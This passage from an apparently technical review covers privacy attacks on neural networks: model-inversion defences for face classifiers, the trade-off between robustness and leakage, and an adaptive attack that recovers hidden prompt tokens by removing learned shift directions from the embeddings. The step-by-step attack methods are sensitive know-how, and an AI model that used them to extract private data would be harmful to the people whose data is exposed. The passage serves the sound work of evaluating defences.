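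They tested the causal claim with AT-AT, short for anti-adversarial training. At each step the procedure takes a photograph x of one person, y, and picks another person, y′, at random. It finds an alteration δ, too small to see, that makes the current network answer y′, and then trains the network to give that answer. The full loss is

loss(x, y) + λ · loss(x + δ, y′)

The first term keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary photographs. The second rewards it for following the faint pattern in δ instead of the visible face. This training cut attack accuracy from 84 to 6.5 per cent in the ten-network experiment.

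The adapted attacks by Smith and colleagues did no better than the standard one against AT-AT on FaceScrub, and their second scorer gave a similarly low figure. But AT-AT makes the classifier very easy to fool. Changing each pixel by at most 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, about an eighth of one grey level, made it misclassify every photograph. The undefended network still classified 90 per cent of photographs correctly under the same attack. Smith and colleagues regard AT-AT as a tool for testing the theory rather than a practical defence. Its protection also seems to depend on tuning, since Zhang and colleagues measured 20.7 per cent for their own version on FaceScrub.

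Torp and colleagues fitted a regression to 18 networks, all either undefended or defended with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. Its pseudo-R² was 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). A one-point drop in leakage was associated with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of accuracy on altered photographs, depending on the size of the alteration. The higher estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 58.3. Torp and colleagues expected the relationship to fail for defences that only obstruct gradients.

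The published formula did fail at first, with a pseudo-R² of 0.32 when Smith and colleagues applied it to 32 networks with other kinds of training. They then refitted the regression to 16 networks of the original four kinds and predicted leakage for the same 32 networks. With the standard attack and scorer, the pseudo-R² was 0.60 and the typical error was 28 percentage points. With the strongest attack and the adversarially trained scorer, the pseudo-R² was 0.74 and the typical error was 16 points.

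NegLS shows why the adapted attacks improved the predictions. On FaceScrub, its accuracy under alterations of 0.0005 is 78 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the undefended network, so it is nearly as robust. The proposed trade-off implies that NegLS should therefore leak, and it does leak under the adapted attack.

Trap-MID fits this pattern less well. On the same dataset, Trap-MID and TL-DMI have almost the same robustness. Alterations of 0.0005 fooled both every time, and under alterations of 0.00001 they were right 86 and 84 per cent of the time, respectively. But the strongest inversion attack reached 87 per cent on Trap-MID and 46 per cent on TL-DMI. High robustness is therefore a useful warning that a classifier that looks private may leak, but classifiers with low robustness may leak too.

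The evidence for a connection with Peng and colleagues' geometric account is mixed. For NegLS, the gradients visibly traced eyes, nose and mouth even though the standard attack failed. But the alignment score predicted leakage poorly across the 32 networks, with a pseudo-R² of 0.085.

### Principal components against adversarial examples

An earlier dispute over principal components shows how much the choice of baseline matters. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* proposed training a classifier only on the leading components of its input, so that an attacker couldn't exploit the others. It reported that successful alterations had to be up to five times larger, even when the attacker knew about the defence.

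*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* repeated the test on handwritten digits, with 26 small networks that kept between 9 and 784 components. Fooling the most robust one, which kept 25, took alterations nearly three times as large as fooling the same network with all 784. But almost any ordinary convolutional network, the usual type for images, was harder to fool and more accurate with no defence than that network was with one. Projecting the images onto the leading components first did not make a convolutional network more robust.

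Evaluators can make the same mistake in a privacy test. If truncation makes a leaky classifier less leaky, they should also compare the truncated classifier with the least leaky undefended classifier of similar accuracy.

### A learned transform that hid most of the words

Sometimes an adaptive attack is simpler than the defence. Roopa and Roopa (2026), in *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, tried to hide prompts from the company that runs a language model. The user's computer uses a public table to convert each token (a word or part of one) into a vector of 5,120 numbers. A small trained network then shifts the vectors before they leave the computer. The language model scored 80.7 per cent on a multiple-choice test with the shifted vectors and 82.3 per cent without the shift.

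The privacy test matched each shifted vector to the nearest table entry. On 96 short prompts, this gave the wrong token 59.7 per cent of the time.

The adaptive attacker submits chosen text to a copy of the network and subtracts the known table entries from the results, which leaves the shifts. The shifts lie mostly along a few directions. The attacker finds the 64 most important directions, removes them from an intercepted prompt and from the table, and repeats the lookup. This recovered all 2,794 tokens without training a decoder.

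Suppose, for example, that three numbers represent each word and the network changes only the first, so (3, 1, 2) arrives as (9, 1, 2). The nearest table entry may now be a different word, but an attacker who ignores the first number and looks for an entry ending in (1, 2) finds the original. Discarding dimensions helps the attacker with the real network too, because the remaining 5,056 still identify the token.

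Keeping the trained network secret wouldn't help much, because directions learned from one copy worked against another trained by the same recipe in all 42 pairings. The attacker still needs such a copy and the ability to run it on text they choose. Roopa and Roopa didn't test an attacker who only watches ordinary traffic, and they ran the attack with the network's optional random noise switched off.

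### Attackers without the weights

A defender can reasonably object that the inversion studies assume an unusually strong attacker. Smith, Torp and their colleagues give the attacker the classifier's weights and a generator trained on high-quality portraits, and nearly all their results concern celebrity faces. Torp's group notes that some query-only attacks have beaten older white-box attacks on small images, but expects the newest white-box attacks to do better at high resolution. This is consistent with the results for SMILE, which did clearly worse than an attacker with the weights.

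The objection is weaker for defences that only obstruct gradients. The local copy that a SMILE attacker searches has its own skip connections and no tanh in its head, so those obstacles don't automatically carry over. The copy may still learn the original's overconfident scores. The three inversion studies by Smith, Torp, Zhang and their colleagues don't test this.

The most relevant result depends on the deployment. If a phone app contains the classifier, its users can extract the weights, so the white-box result matters most. An operator who keeps the weights on a server can also report a query-only test, provided the report states how many queries the attacker made and what each one returned. An unusual kind of medical scan may have no public generator comparable to those for faces, in which case results from FaceScrub could overstate the risk considerably.
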